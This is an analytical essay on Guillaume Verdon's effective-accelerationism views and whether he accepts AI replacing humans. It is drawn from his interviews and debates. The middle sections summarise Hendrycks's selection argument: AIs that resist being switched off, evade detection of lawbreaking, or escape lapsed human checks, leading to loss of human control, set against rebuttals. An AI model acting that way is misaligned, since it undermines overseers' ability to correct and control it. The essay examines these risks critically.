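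In the same interview he explained how he had chosen the character's opinions. He believed that social media pushes every argument towards two extremes, and people worried about AI safety already held one. Whatever his own views, he decided to take the "antipodal point", the position directly opposite theirs, to create a second pole. This goes further than the exaggeration he had admitted to Fridman in 2023, which would still show the direction of his real views. An opinion chosen because it is the opposite of someone else's may reveal very little about the speaker.

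If Verdon's later account is accurate, Mowshowitz and the friend on Discord were both reading too much into the tweets. But the account is convenient for him, and he gave it more than two years after the unmasking. It also fits the posts he wrote to win an audience better than it fits the manifesto, which he says he wrote in his last two weeks of holiday before starting Extropic because he wanted to try his hand at philosophy.

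### The abandoned debates

A debate with an informed opponent might have settled some of this dispute. Mowshowitz reports that Beff Jezos had already backed out of one with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns about the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz doesn't say why.

In the days after the unmasking, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster known for long interviews with AI researchers, offered to debate Verdon. Verdon, who had earlier been keen to appear on Patel's podcast, refused to debate him in any form and accused him of being a crypto grifter who wanted to promote worthless coins. Patel offered to stream the debate live without a moderator, in case Verdon was worried about unfair treatment, but Verdon still declined.

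Mowshowitz saw a pattern, but he was not a neutral witness. The refusals are poor evidence that Verdon had something to hide, because at about the same time he was arranging a debate with Connor Leahy, which took place. Leahy was at least as determined an opponent of fast AI development as the other two. Verdon's accusation against Patel was about character, not the future of humanity. By 2026 Verdon was telling Manifold that he was "happy to debate anyone one-on-one", though he complained that debating took a lot of work when he could be building chips.

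### What changed for Verdon

Once Verdon was publicly identified as Beff Jezos in December 2023, a shocking post from the account could drive customers or engineers away from his company, Extropic. The company's announcement introduced a chief technology officer, Trevor McCourt, and a principal architect, Christopher Chamberland, who had led quantum computing work at Amazon and IBM before leaving the field to join. It also invited others to apply. People like these can easily find work elsewhere, and some of them might not want to work for someone seen as welcoming human extinction.

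On 30 December, four weeks after Forbes exposed Verdon, Fortune reported his opinions on billionaires and space. The article, *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023), noted that he had been speaking openly as himself on podcasts since the unmasking.

Verdon told Fridman that, now people knew who he was, "they know where to apply pressure to silence me". He meant the powerful AI companies he liked to criticise, but investors and employees can have the same effect without intending it.

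He would therefore probably have sounded milder in 2024 whatever he believed. For example, if he was certain to soften his tone after changing his views, and 90% likely to soften it otherwise, someone who had thought a change 50% likely should raise that estimate only to about 53% after hearing him speak gently about humanity. A new and specific answer would be stronger evidence, especially one that his backers had no reason to want.

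Verdon told Fridman that "restricting your speech back propagates to restricting your thoughts", and that the pseudonym had let him explore ideas he would not otherwise have had. If he was right, losing it might have changed what he believed as well as how he spoke, perhaps without his noticing.

Verdon also had some reason not to soften his views. Tan, Masad and Srinivasan had invested in Extropic knowing e/acc well, some of them liked it, and they had no obvious wish to see him renounce it. On Twitter he hardly softened. He insulted Patel within days of being unmasked, and after a courteous debate with Leahy he accused Leahy of calling for violence. He was milder mostly in long conversations, where he had already been fairly mild as Beff Jezos in March 2023.

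## The Lex Fridman interview of December 2023

In an almost three-hour conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon gave his fullest early answer to the charge that he would let AI replace humanity. He spoke under his own name, to many listeners who had probably never read the manifesto. Fridman was friendly and shared Verdon's love of physics, but kept returning to the dangers of AI. He asked whether AI would replace humans, how likely it was to kill them, and whether Verdon wanted to live forever.

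### Geocentrism again

Shortly before the question about replacement, Verdon complained that the term "artificial general intelligence" is too human-centred, because it treats a human-like mind as the general kind. He said human intelligence is a single point in a very large space of possible intelligences, and compared realising this to discovering that the Earth goes round the Sun. He admitted it was humbling and "a bit scary", but said people had survived the earlier discovery and gained from it. Satellites now monitor the Sun and warn us of flares. He expected a less human-centred idea of intelligence to bring "a massive benefit to our wellbeing" too.

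The July 2022 manifesto had used the comparison with Copernicus against a moral view. Verdon now used it against a factual belief about where our minds rank, and he added that humans would benefit. But it is little comfort that humanity survived the Copernican revolution, because that revolution gave no other planet power over the Earth, while minds that outperform ours might acquire power over us.

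Fridman asked whether people could still find beauty and meaning in human experience. Verdon replied that he found them in the whole machine of humans, technology, capital and memes, each of which puts pressure on the others. He wanted e/acc to appreciate this "in a way that's not just centered on humanity" and to cherish life and consciousness. He said that "the options are to grow or die", so people had a duty to spread this state of matter to preserve it.

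### Replacement, merger and coexistence

Fridman then supposed that AI could "carry that same flame forward" and asked whether Verdon was concerned that it would replace humans.

Verdon didn't answer yes or no. He recalled realising, as a physicist, that people would not work out the universe with only pen and paper. He said that "letting go of a bit of agency" to machines had given physicists far more power to understand it. Humanity now had a similar choice, he said, and should accept AI's help so that "we're taken along" as civilisation grows. He added that "we may dilute ourselves", since many workers might be AI, but that people who combined with AI out of self-interest would enjoy much more growth and prosperity.

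He thought "the most likely future" was one in which humans augment themselves with AI. He believed they had already started, through the phones they carry everywhere and the Tesla cars that share their drivers' view of the road. He expected wearable devices that perceive what their owners perceive to come next. He also expected AI that is "not anchored to anything biological", and said that "both will coexist".

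Verdon was therefore predicting that people would merge with machines and coexist with other, independent machines. This was a more specific forecast of human survival than anything in the manifesto. But a phone is a very mild form of merger, since its owner can leave it at home, and Verdon gave no date. His answer is compatible with a world of people with better gadgets in 2040 and a world with machines and almost no people in 3000.

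The word "dilute" is less comforting, because a diluted substance is still present but may have no noticeable effect. Under the definition used here, humans who survived as a tiny minority with no influence on events would have been replaced. However, Verdon was speaking only of workers, and a company staffed mostly by AI could still have human owners.

Verdon also argued that augmented humans and machines would get along, because companies are already superintelligences made of people and technology, and trade restrains them. A supermarket chain is far more capable than any of its customers and trades with them peacefully, but it also employs people, depends on human customers and answers to human judges. Fridman later raised much the same objection, hoping that AI would not fail in some way of its own, "because you're describing human systems mostly right now". Verdon replied by listing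 competing AI companies, which showed that none had a monopoly, but people ran all of those companies and bought their products.

Verdon was willing to let AI take part in politics. He wanted free speech for language models because he thought "synthetic intelligences" would at some point have good ideas about how to steer civilisation. When Fridman worried about swarms of bots, Verdon suggested certifying which accounts belonged to humans and labelling the rest. These proposals give some idea of how humans and AI might coexist, but not of who would decide if they disagreed.

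He then undercut this reassurance by saying that whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth "will be where we ...", which he attributed to physical principles. If that is true, his forecast of coexistence depends on humans combined with AI growing faster than AI alone. If humans slow growth down, the same principle favours a future without them, or one in which they no longer matter.

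Verdon said people could either join the acceleration or give up technology and "move back in the forest". He left out the possibility that people accept every available upgrade and machines surpass them anyway.

He took humanity's side more plainly when the conversation turned to aliens. He said people should increase their capabilities quickly in case "a form of AI" or a civilisation from another planet disrupts us, and he stressed the importance of "becoming formidable as humans". He was describing AI as a possible threat to "us", and someone indifferent to whether humans or machines prevailed would have had no reason to put it that way.

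### Hendrycks's selection argument

Fridman cited Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher whom Verdon (Beff Jezos) had earlier backed out of debating, to challenge the premise that humans would help growth. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks agrees with Verdon that AI development is an evolutionary process. He thinks it could end with humanity losing control of its future.

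Hendrycks starts from conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Natural selection operates on any population whose members vary, whose later members resemble earlier ones, and in which some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks argues that web browsers evolved in the same way, as users abandoned Internet Explorer and other browsers copied Chrome. AI systems meet the conditions too, because there are many different ones, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers and competitors copy whatever works.

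Hendrycks then asks which traits will spread. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. If a company can easily switch off one AI but has built its daily operations around another, the second is more likely to survive. If one business tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has a few more options, so it will sometimes win. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, says an AI behaves selfishly when it helps people build more intelligent AIs that are harder to understand, because humans then have less control.

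In these stories, machines can take over without anyone wanting them to. Managers check an AI's work carefully at first, find nothing to correct for months, and stop checking to save money. Companies that hand over decisions to AI take business from those that refuse.

Hendrycks considers whether AIs might evolve to be kind to us, as many animals are to one another. Animals often help those who can return the favour, but humans would have little to offer machines that did everything better. Animals also help their relatives, and Hendrycks points out that we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs. Cooperative groups can outcompete selfish ones, but a group of AIs might do better without human members.

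Hendrycks cites Fisher's theorem, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord had used to defend variety. He agrees that varied groups adapt better and often make better decisions, and accepts that AIs may at first want humans for that reason. But adding toddlers to a jury of adults does not make it more accurate. If he is right about how far AI will surpass us, the manifesto's best reason for keeping humans will no longer hold when humans need it.

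The argument is strongest as an account of how people could lose control without anyone choosing it. Selection will favour whatever spreads in a given environment, but Hendrycks's conditions don't establish that selfishness will spread. That depends on who or what is doing the selecting, and Verdon replied on this point.

### Wolves, dogs and buyers

Verdon agreed that the market was already putting AIs through an evolutionary process. A model is alive, in a sense, while a company runs copies of it for customers, and companies run the models people find useful. Humans had turned wolves into dogs, which are "very aligned", and he saw an opportunity to steer AI in the same way. His reassurance depends on people paired with AI being able to compete with AI alone, a premise he defended cautiously. He thought people were much stronger when paired with AI, and he was not convinced that AI on its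 own would outcompete such pairs.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich develop the comparison with dogs much further. They call a species domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Lewontin's conditions apply to dogs as much as to wolves, but breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, so selection produced obedience. They accuse Hendrycks of using a definition of natural selection broad enough to cover both animals, then drawing conclusions that fit only wolves. They argue that people decided which AI systems to develop and release, and that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild.

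They also deny that fierce competition has to make products more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines with bad records and regulators enforce standards. Nuclear power has become safer too. These examples support only part of Verdon's position. He told Fridman that companies should be liable for what their AI does, and he expected customers to demand independent audits, but he opposed "heavy-handed regulations". The best defence of his dog comparison therefore relies partly on regulation, which he distrusted.

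Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. They also concede that AIs that "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources, would be as dangerous as Hendrycks fears.

Hendrycks had anticipated much of this reply in an appendix. He argues that people who choose between AIs are often under pressure themselves, so they select whatever keeps them competitive, even if they would prefer something safer. They can also reward the wrong thing, as in his story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for jumping into the Seine to save a drowning child. The dog kept rescuing children and getting steaks until people realised that it was pushing them in. Fridman made a similar point when he objected that markets suffer from poor information and manipulation. Verdon answered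 that this was why people needed free speech and the free flow of information. Those would help once somebody had noticed that the wrong thing was being rewarded.

Breeders also never had to compete with their dogs for the right to choose the next litter, whereas AIs may come to do much of the buying. Consider an invented example. People direct 100 units of spending a year, which grows by 3% annually. AIs that run companies and investment funds direct 1 unit, which grows by 50%. The two amounts are equal after t years, when

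100 × 1.03^t = 1.5^t,

so t = ln 100 / ln(1.5/1.03), or about 12 years.

After ten years, people would still direct about 70% of the spending, and the dog comparison would look sound. After twenty years, they would direct about 5%. Their spending would have risen by 80%, so they might feel richer than ever, but human choice would no longer dominate selection, and an AI that pleased other AIs would spread faster than one that pleased people.

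The result depends mainly on the gap between the growth rates. If the AIs started with a tenth as much, they would need only about six more years to catch up, but if their spending grew by 10% a year instead of 50%, they would need about 70 years in all. Verdon told Fridman that he doubted AI would take off suddenly and expected "one big exponential", and the example assumes only exponential growth. The 50% growth has to last only 12 years, so the example still works even though such growth can't last forever.

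Verdon's best answer would be that AIs could direct spending on people's behalf. A pension fund manager may control far more money than any of the savers, but the money belongs to the savers. If people own the companies and funds, and can dismiss an AI that serves them badly, human preferences will continue to shape AI long after machines place most of the orders. He could also say that the effects of selection last, so AIs selected for a decade to please people might themselves choose suppliers that please people.

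This answer could be right, but only if owners can tell whether their AIs are serving them and still have the power to replace them. A taste for pleasing humans would also have to survive competition with AIs that lack it. Verdon didn't argue for either condition in the interview. When Fridman asked about unintended consequences, he replied that the possible benefits of augmenting ourselves were unimaginably large.

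*Evolvable AI*, a later paper by the biologists Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, clarifies the dispute by separating "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. Müller warned in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper that evolving AI systems "will be particularly hard to control". Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that we are further from that danger than they suggest, but he accepted that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

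Verdon's comparison of AIs to dogs assumes a breeder who chooses which traits survive. The manifesto, however, calls for letting civilisation "dynamically adapt by itself", which is closer to an ecosystem. Verdon could reconcile the two while people are the main buyers, because their purchases in a free market would select AIs much as a breeder selects dogs. If AIs become the main buyers, he would have to choose between leaving the market alone and keeping humans in charge of the selection.

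### No number for doom

Fridman asked Verdon for his p(doom), the probability that AI eventually kills all or most humans. Verdon declined to give one and called the exercise "very sloppy". He said a proper estimate would have to cover every possible future, but anxious people imagine mostly bad ones because evolution made them alert to danger. He also argued that the world is chaotic, so small uncertainties grow large over time, and that anyone who could forecast well enough to make such an estimate would be rich from trading shares.

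Verdon is right that such estimates are rough. But he had described his own "most likely future" only minutes before, which is also a judgement of probability. Chaos makes it as hard to forecast that augmented humans will live alongside AI as to forecast that AI will kill them. Verdon did make one general prediction, that physics favours systems that grow and replicate. A general prediction can be sound even when the details are unpredictable, just as we can know that July will be warmer than January without knowing which days it will rain. But this one doesn't tell us whether humans will be among the systems that grow.

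Verdon said that a few people controlling AI, especially companies allied with a government, had "a much higher likelihood" of causing disaster than scenarios from the *Terminator* films. He called this "the darkest timeline" and was concerned for people living under tyranny. He challenged those who feared AI itself to trace the chain of events that leads to doom and give a probability for each step. He said that he usually found at least one step highly unlikely.

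The challenge is useful, but it conflicts with his own demand that a forecast cover all futures, because we learn little about the other routes to disaster by finding a weak step in one. If a route requires five steps, each with a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, its probability is only about 3%. With twenty independent routes of that kind, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 47%.

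His refusal is also hard to reconcile with the "zero or near zero" that Torres quotes from him, because someone who can't estimate a risk can't know that it is close to zero. His comments to Fridman make his view of the danger less clear, though he plainly thought it smaller than the danger of tyranny.

Fridman pressed Verdon on whether an AI could become the tyrant, starting by allocating resources more efficiently and ending by deciding that humans were dispensable, because equations have trouble capturing "the basic value of human life". Verdon replied that central control has never been the best way to run anything. He said that even an AI chief executive would struggle if 10,000 employees reported to it directly, so intelligence would spread into many smaller systems. This addressed Fridman's final question, about centralised power, but gave no reason to think that the smaller systems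 would value human life. Verdon also did not say in his reply that he valued it himself.

### Future humans and flourishing

He came closest to saying so when he explained why he thought stopping AI would be wrong. He said AI could help civilisation spread to other planets and support a larger population. He felt he had to bring about that future "out of responsibility to the future humans we could carry".

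This gives a reason to prefer a future with humans in it, because filling the galaxy with machines would not fulfil a duty to future people. Verdon said nothing so explicit in the manifesto. The remark helped his case against a halt to AI, but he chose to appeal to future humans when he could have made the same argument with future minds of any kind.

If Verdon owes something to all the humans who might one day live, he also has to weigh the loss from delay against the chance that none of them will exist. Hendrycks argues that people with cosmic ambitions would lose, at worst, a few colonised galaxies for each year of delay, whereas extinction would lose everything. When Fridman asked whether there was a middle ground between a halt and full speed, Verdon answered that the market would supply the caution, since nobody invests in things that harm them.

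Later, he said that e/acc and effective altruism were both trying to "ensure humanity flourishes, and gets to grow", but differed over the "loss function", an engineer's term for the quantity a system is designed to minimise. By his account, effective altruists count pleasure and suffering, which can lead them to worry about shrimp or to approve of people who do nothing but enjoy themselves. He preferred to measure civilisation by its energy use, which he considered objective and very hard to game.

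Energy use is easy to measure, but a civilisation could increase it just by wasting energy. A more serious problem is that the measure doesn't include the people Verdon had just mentioned. He evidently saw energy use as a sign that humanity was doing well, and it may be a reasonable one as long as humans are the ones using the energy.

Fridman also read Verdon the goals from "What the F* is e/acc?", including human flourishing and humanity's spread beyond Earth, and asked him to build on them. Verdon answered that the goal was for the "human techno-capital memetic machine" to become aware of itself and engineer its own growth. He said the process that produced us "is good and we should keep it going", and called this "the core thesis". He mentioned human flourishing unprompted when comparing e/acc with its rival, but when asked for its central aim, he described a machine with humans as one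 of its parts.

### Death and forks

Towards the end, Fridman asked whether Verdon would like to be immortal. Verdon said no and declared himself "for death". He argued that "everything must die at some point", including companies, empires and people, because death makes room for youth and novelty. He said a king who never died would be a problem. He did want people to have longer lives and bigger brains so that they could keep learning in a more complicated world.

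When Fridman asked whether he was attached to his own body and mind, Verdon said there would be "better versions of myself in the future". Fridman suggested the word "forks", and Verdon agreed, adding "Genetic forks, or other". Genetic forks could simply be children, while the others might be digital copies or entirely new minds. Verdon did not think that he was "an optimum that needs to stick around forever". His answers suggest that he was not chiefly interested in saving himself by uploading his mind, and many transhumanists would find them disappointing.

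It would be unfair to read this as a wish for human extinction. Parents expect to die before their children and hope the children will do better, but they do not want the family to end. Verdon listed companies, empires and people among the things that must die, but not species. Still, if death is good because it makes room for something better adapted, the same argument could apply to humanity as a whole, and Verdon gave no reason why it shouldn't.

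### The manifesto and the interview side by side

The table compares what the founders wrote about the long-term future in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with what Verdon told Fridman. "New" means new since that text, not necessarily first said in the interview. For example, Beff Jezos had already told Grimes in March 2023 that he wanted AIs that work for humans. Verdon did not withdraw the earlier statements that are missing from the interview, and Fridman did not ask about them. Verdon still thought that our notion of life should be less "biocentric", which is similar to, but milder than, the earlier line about having no allegiance to the biological substrate.

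| Subject | July 2022 | December 2023 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geocentrism | Human-centred moral views will one day look as outdated as geocentrism | Human intelligence is one point in a large space, and accepting this will benefit people | Repeated, with a benefit to humans added |
| Growth | The universe favours matter that captures more energy | The world converges on whatever grows most | Repeated |
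| Consciousness | Life and intelligence must spread beyond the solar system to maintain themselves | People have a duty to spread life and consciousness in order to preserve them | Repeated |
| Forks | Fear of evolutionary forks would have prevented human intelligence | Better forks of Verdon himself will come | Repeated, and applied to himself |
| Humans and AI together | No forecast | Augmented humans and non-biological AI "will coexist" | New |
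| Aligned AI | No forecast that AI will serve people | Buyers will select useful, aligned AI | New |
| Future humans | No stated duty to them | A responsibility to the humans a larger civilisation could support | New |
| Biological substrate | "No particular allegiance" to it | Not mentioned | No longer said |
| Posthumanism | Beff Jezos accepts the label | Not mentioned | No longer said |
| Moving minds off biology | Necessary for consciousness to reach the stars | Not mentioned | No longer said |
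| Unconscious "zombie" AI | No need to worry, because evolution disfavours it | Not mentioned | No longer said |

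## Debates and interviews from 2024 to 2026

After the Fridman interview, Verdon debated two well-known critics and gave long interviews to several hosts who liked him. Comparing these conversations by audience can help show whether he told critics that humans would be safe but told friendly hosts that humans didn't matter. That would be hard to detect from any single conversation.

### Connor Leahy, February 2024

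Leahy runs Conjecture, an AI safety company, and thinks society must limit competition to build dangerous technology. Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a podcast for people who follow AI research, released his three-hour debate with Verdon on 3 February 2024 as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*.

They spent much of the first half-hour on whether society should ban any technology. One example was leaded petrol, which drivers bought for decades while the lead damaged children's brains. It disappeared mainly because governments banned it. That history is awkward for Verdon's case for safe AI, which relies on buyers rejecting products that harm them.

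They also discussed a method for causing "false vacuum collapse". Some physicists suspect that empty space isn't in its lowest possible energy state. If so, a machine that pushed a small region into a lower state might start a change that spread at nearly the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached. Anyone who would ban such a machine accepts that some knowledge is too dangerous to use, but they don't necessarily care about humans in particular, since the collapse would destroy silicon minds too. Leaded petrol is a better test of whether someone cares about people, because it harms children but not computers.

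The debaters then spent 13 minutes on growth versus value and ten on whether facts about nature can tell us what we ought to do, and later returned to morality for another 15 minutes. In a footnote to *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Verdon did "briefly clearly admit" that free energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake.

Verdon's admission that he values something besides growth is the most important concession reported from the debate. If he valued only growth, he would have no reason to prefer a future with humans over an equally energetic one without them. The other value might give him a reason, but the footnote doesn't name it. He may value human life for its own sake, or he may value consciousness, which the founders had prized since 2022 and which machines might supply.

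Mowshowitz also complains that Verdon would make a modest claim, often introduced with words like "all we are asking for is", and then a much stronger one a few minutes later. Both debaters called this sort of move a "bait and switch". If Mowshowitz is right, the message could vary within one conversation, and listeners could find a clip of either version.

The debate's chapter on existential risk came near the end and lasted nine minutes, while institutions and regulation took up 36. Leahy evidently thought it better to press Verdon on what he valued and whom he trusted with power. Verdon complained afterwards that Leahy had been grandstanding, and invited Eliezer Yudkowsky to debate him instead. Mowshowitz replied that the first two hours had examined Verdon's positions far more than Leahy's. That was a reasonable use of the time, since Leahy's views were already clear.

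### Vitalik Buterin, 2026

Buterin was a different sort of opponent because he also wants technology to accelerate. His alternative, d/acc, would prioritize technologies that protect people. He and Verdon debated the two views in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, which had aired by 9 April 2026, when the parent company, a16z, reposted it as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Marc Andreessen co-founded a16z, an investment firm, so Verdon was among people sympathetic to his views. The host, Eddy Lazzarin, has also recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause".

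Leahy had asked whether society should forbid some technologies. With Buterin, the question was whether anyone can steer acceleration, which bears more directly on human survival. If people can steer it, then whether those with influence want humans to survive matters a great deal. Otherwise, Verdon's preferences have little bearing on the outcome.

According to a16z crypto, Buterin's side wants to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. Concentrated power means that a few people use AI to rule everyone else, which Verdon fears as much as Buterin does. Loss of control means that no humans are in charge, and it calls for different remedies. The debaters spent about 18 minutes on open software, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines. Like bayeslord's 2023 proposal to spread models widely, these measures help mainly against concentrated power.

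They talked for about as long about autonomous agents and artificial life, and then about cryptocurrency as a "trust layer between humans and AI". People need such a layer only if they and independent machines both exist and deal with each other, so in that part of the discussion the speakers assumed that humans and AI would coexist, at least for the next few years.

### Among supporters in February 2024

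The day after the Leahy debate came out, Verdon joined a Twitter Space with a friendly host and audience. According to the transcript published by AlphaGrowth, he said his mission since he was seven or eight had been to understand physics, then work out which technologies could do most for the growth of civilisation "in scope and scale", and then build them.

Verdon had told Leahy that growth wasn't everything, but within a day of the debate's release he told supporters in a Space that he had organised his life around it. Both statements can be true, since he might want growth for what it does for people. In the same Space he described e/acc's campaign as "memetic warfare for the betterment of humankind", and said he wanted to find the ways of living that "will benefit us most" and bring the most growth. He didn't say which he would choose if he couldn't have both. Leahy had spent hours asking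 him about that choice, but nobody in the Space had a reason to.

He extended the comparison with dogs that he had used with Fridman, saying that a laboratory trying to make a "super duper wolf" might let a werewolf escape. He thought AI safety researchers were doing something similar by deliberately looking for dangerous abilities that a business would have no reason to want.

Some businesses and most armies do want dangerous abilities, though. Criminals and governments both value tools that break into computers, and can pay for them. As Verdon says, safety researchers could create something dangerous while testing for it, but criminals and governments would keep looking for dangerous abilities even if the researchers stopped.

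Verdon also mocked people who want to halt AI until someone can show that it has no chance, not even "epsilon", of doing something terrible. He said nobody will ever show that. He is right that no useful technology could pass such a test, but mathematicians use epsilon for any very small number, and the size matters here. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody amounts to eight million deaths on average, while a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000, which better medicine might easily outweigh.

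The cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024) to early listeners on 9 February and to everyone three days later. In the notes, the hosts list their earlier interviews with Yudkowsky, Leahy and other safety researchers under the heading "The Decels", e/acc's derogatory name for people who want to slow down. Despite the episode's title, the hosts raised some hard subjects. They spent ten minutes on whether the aim should be to maximise human happiness and more than six on whether e/acc forgets the poorer half of society, but under two and a half on a chapter called "AI Humans vs. Humans". The hosts, who were sympathetic to e/acc, seem to have worried more about whether growth would be good for people than about human survival.

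They also spent six minutes on the objection that cancer grows too. Critics of e/acc often raise it, and its two versions need different answers.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post on the Leahy debate put the objection more simply, writing that the usual word for the entity most inclined towards growth is "cancer", and that cancer tends to kill its host. Verdon can answer this, because he doesn't think all growth is equal. In June 2026 he said that he was trying to maximise "the coherence time of civilization", or how long it holds together, and a tumour that kills its host quickly does badly by that measure.

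The harder version of the objection appears in a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The commenter imagines a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines to, because the will of the universe is that her nutrients should return to the soil and feed younger things. The doctor then lectures her on the nitrogen cycle. The larger system thrives indefinitely in this example, but the doctor is still wrong to treat the mother as a stage in a process. Verdon's critics accuse him of treating humanity the same way, with machines in the place of the younger things, and a longer-lasting civilisation does not answer that charge.

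The investor Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir, had Verdon on his podcast at some point after the unmasking. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Lonsdale calls e/acc an antidote to gloom that could inspire "a cultural, then technological, renaissance in the West". He says they discussed the best arguments against e/acc and how it is compatible with religion. His description presents e/acc in terms that suit patriotic optimists. The renaissance he describes presumably includes the people of the West, and he doesn't mention leaving biology.

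Some parts of e/acc are easier to reconcile with religion than others. A Christian can build rockets and oppose regulation, and these were the parts Lonsdale's listeners were likely to care about. It is much harder to combine the belief that God made humans in his image with a morality that starts from physics and gives no special standing to any material. In June 2026 Verdon said that the laws of physics were the only fundamental assumptions he recognised.

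### "If humans go away"

Verdon spoke much more directly about replacement in his interview with Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold. They recorded it at Manifest, a Berkeley conference full of people worried about AI. Hsu says in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* that he made it with John Greer and Lei Huang for their documentary *Machine God*. Verdon mentions that the US government had acted that week over Anthropic's models Fable and Mythos. The legal affairs site Lawfare dates the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models to 12 June 2026, so the interview took place in mid-June.

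The audience is hard to classify. Hsu, who questioned Verdon, agreed with him about nearly everything and joked that they had barricaded the door against the "doomers". But the film is for the general public, and Greer admitted that some people at the conference were afraid of Verdon, so Verdon must have known that unfriendly people would watch.

The table sets his answers to this report's five questions beside those he gave in the Space of February 2024.

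| Question | Twitter Space, February 2024 | Manifold, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does he predict? | Markets will favour AIs that are "aligned and positive for us" | People who stay static "die out", while altered humans, merged beings and independent machines all exist |
| Does he value humans for their own sake? | Unclear: he wants what "will benefit us most" as well as the most growth | Unclear: he wants a "substrate-agnostic morality" and calls more intelligence "the ultimate good" |
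| Replacement, merger or coexistence? | A mild merger, in which people use personal AI to augment themselves | All of them, for different groups |
| Does he want it hastened? | Yes | Yes |
| How likely is AI to kill people now alive? | No figure: a dangerous AI would get no customers | No figure: thinking about the danger makes it more likely |

Hsu asked what Verdon would say to someone who was attached to "this ape body" and didn't care how splendid our successors were. Speaking as that person, Hsu said, "If humans go away, nothing can compensate me for that." No one is on record asking a founder this question so clearly before, though Grimes came close in 2023.

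Verdon said he understood the feeling and attributed it to natural selection, which favours creatures that want their genes to continue, so our ancestors must have had this wish. He said ideas compete to persist in much the same way. But he thought people should step back from this competition and take a "mean field view". In physics, a mean-field calculation replaces the separate pulls between particles with an average. In Verdon's version, every tribe and subculture is fighting for territory in one big Petri dish, and all are made of the same rare and precious lifelike matter. He concluded that we need a morality that doesn't depend on what a mind is made of.

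Explaining the origin of a value doesn't show that the value is mistaken. Evolution also explains why parents love their children, and few parents love them less after learning this. It would explain a taste for growth and exploration just as well, yet Verdon doesn't think his own taste for these is suspect. His mean-field comparison also has an implication he may not have intended. Such a calculation works because it doesn't matter which particle is which, so the average can stay exactly the same if machines replace the humans in the dish.

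Verdon did not say whether he would be content or would mind if humans went away. The person Hsu described had asked for a reason to accept that loss, and Verdon offered a viewpoint from which it does not appear as a loss.

### Change or die out

Verdon said that if you stay human and static, "you progressively become low fitness and die out". People could instead remain biological but change quickly, perhaps with AI guiding the changes to their genes. Or they could merge with machines, through anything from wearable devices to invasive implants. He said there would also be machines with no tie to humans, possibly orbiting the Sun.

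Verdon forecasts replacement more explicitly here than he did with Fridman, but only for people who refuse to change. In his forecast, they disappear and their changed relatives live on. The slogan "accelerate or die", which hung over a San Francisco dance floor in 2023, here becomes a prediction about natural selection. When Hsu suggested that the slow would lose out to the fast, Verdon put it more softly, saying "You just get faded out, right?"

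He thought some loss was unavoidable, because a population that stays the same stops fitting a changing world, and one that changes fast loses what he called mutual information with its starting point, meaning that you could tell less and less about the original from its descendants. He said human genes would keep drifting even if every machine were switched off, and asked what it would then mean to preserve what exists now.

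He has a point that nobody who wants humanity to continue can want every feature of it to continue forever. If each generation keeps 99% of whatever made the previous one what it was, about 37% of the original is left after a hundred generations, and less than 1% after five hundred. But few people want every feature to last. They expect their great-great-grandchildren to be strange, and would still be horrified if someone arranged for them to have none. Slow change happens through people who are born, have children and make choices, which isn't true of dying out because something else took the territory.

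Verdon also claimed that accelerationists have a "literal evolutionary advantage". He argued that they build useful things, are rewarded for it, and pass on their genes and ideas, while a pessimist in a bunker drops out of the gene pool. Hsu later joked that people could always join the Amish, but the Amish are a serious counterexample. They refuse much modern technology, yet they have large families and double in number roughly every twenty years. Their success does depend on neighbours leaving them in peace, which machines competing for land might not do. The threat to people who opt out therefore comes from what others do to them, which laws can affect.

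Verdon said that anything that could happen would happen, and that he was "at peace with all these paths". In his view, people have no power to stop progress and can only avoid harming themselves through their own mistakes and causing unnecessary suffering along the way.

Later in the same recording, Greer asked how it felt to be an important voice at such a moment. Verdon replied that "the world is way more steerable than you think". He wanted to steer American policy, public opinion and the direction of technology, and believed he was making progress on all of them. His answer described a world that determined people can shape. This contrasts sharply with his earlier answer to Hsu's question about humans disappearing, in which he described to the same audience a process that nobody controls.

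He could reply that people can influence how technology develops even if they can't stop it. That is coherent, but if he can push technology towards open-source AI and away from central control, he can presumably also push it towards or away from futures that keep a place for unaltered humans. He would then need to say which of those futures he favours.

### The risk he wouldn't trade

Hsu also put the best version of the safety argument to Verdon. He said worried people would happily accept variety and experimentation as long as someone reduced the chance of things going very badly wrong for humans. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade". He argued that the same wild experimentation produces both the rare, extreme events that might ruin us and the rare, extreme inventions that bring progress, so preventing the first would also prevent the second.

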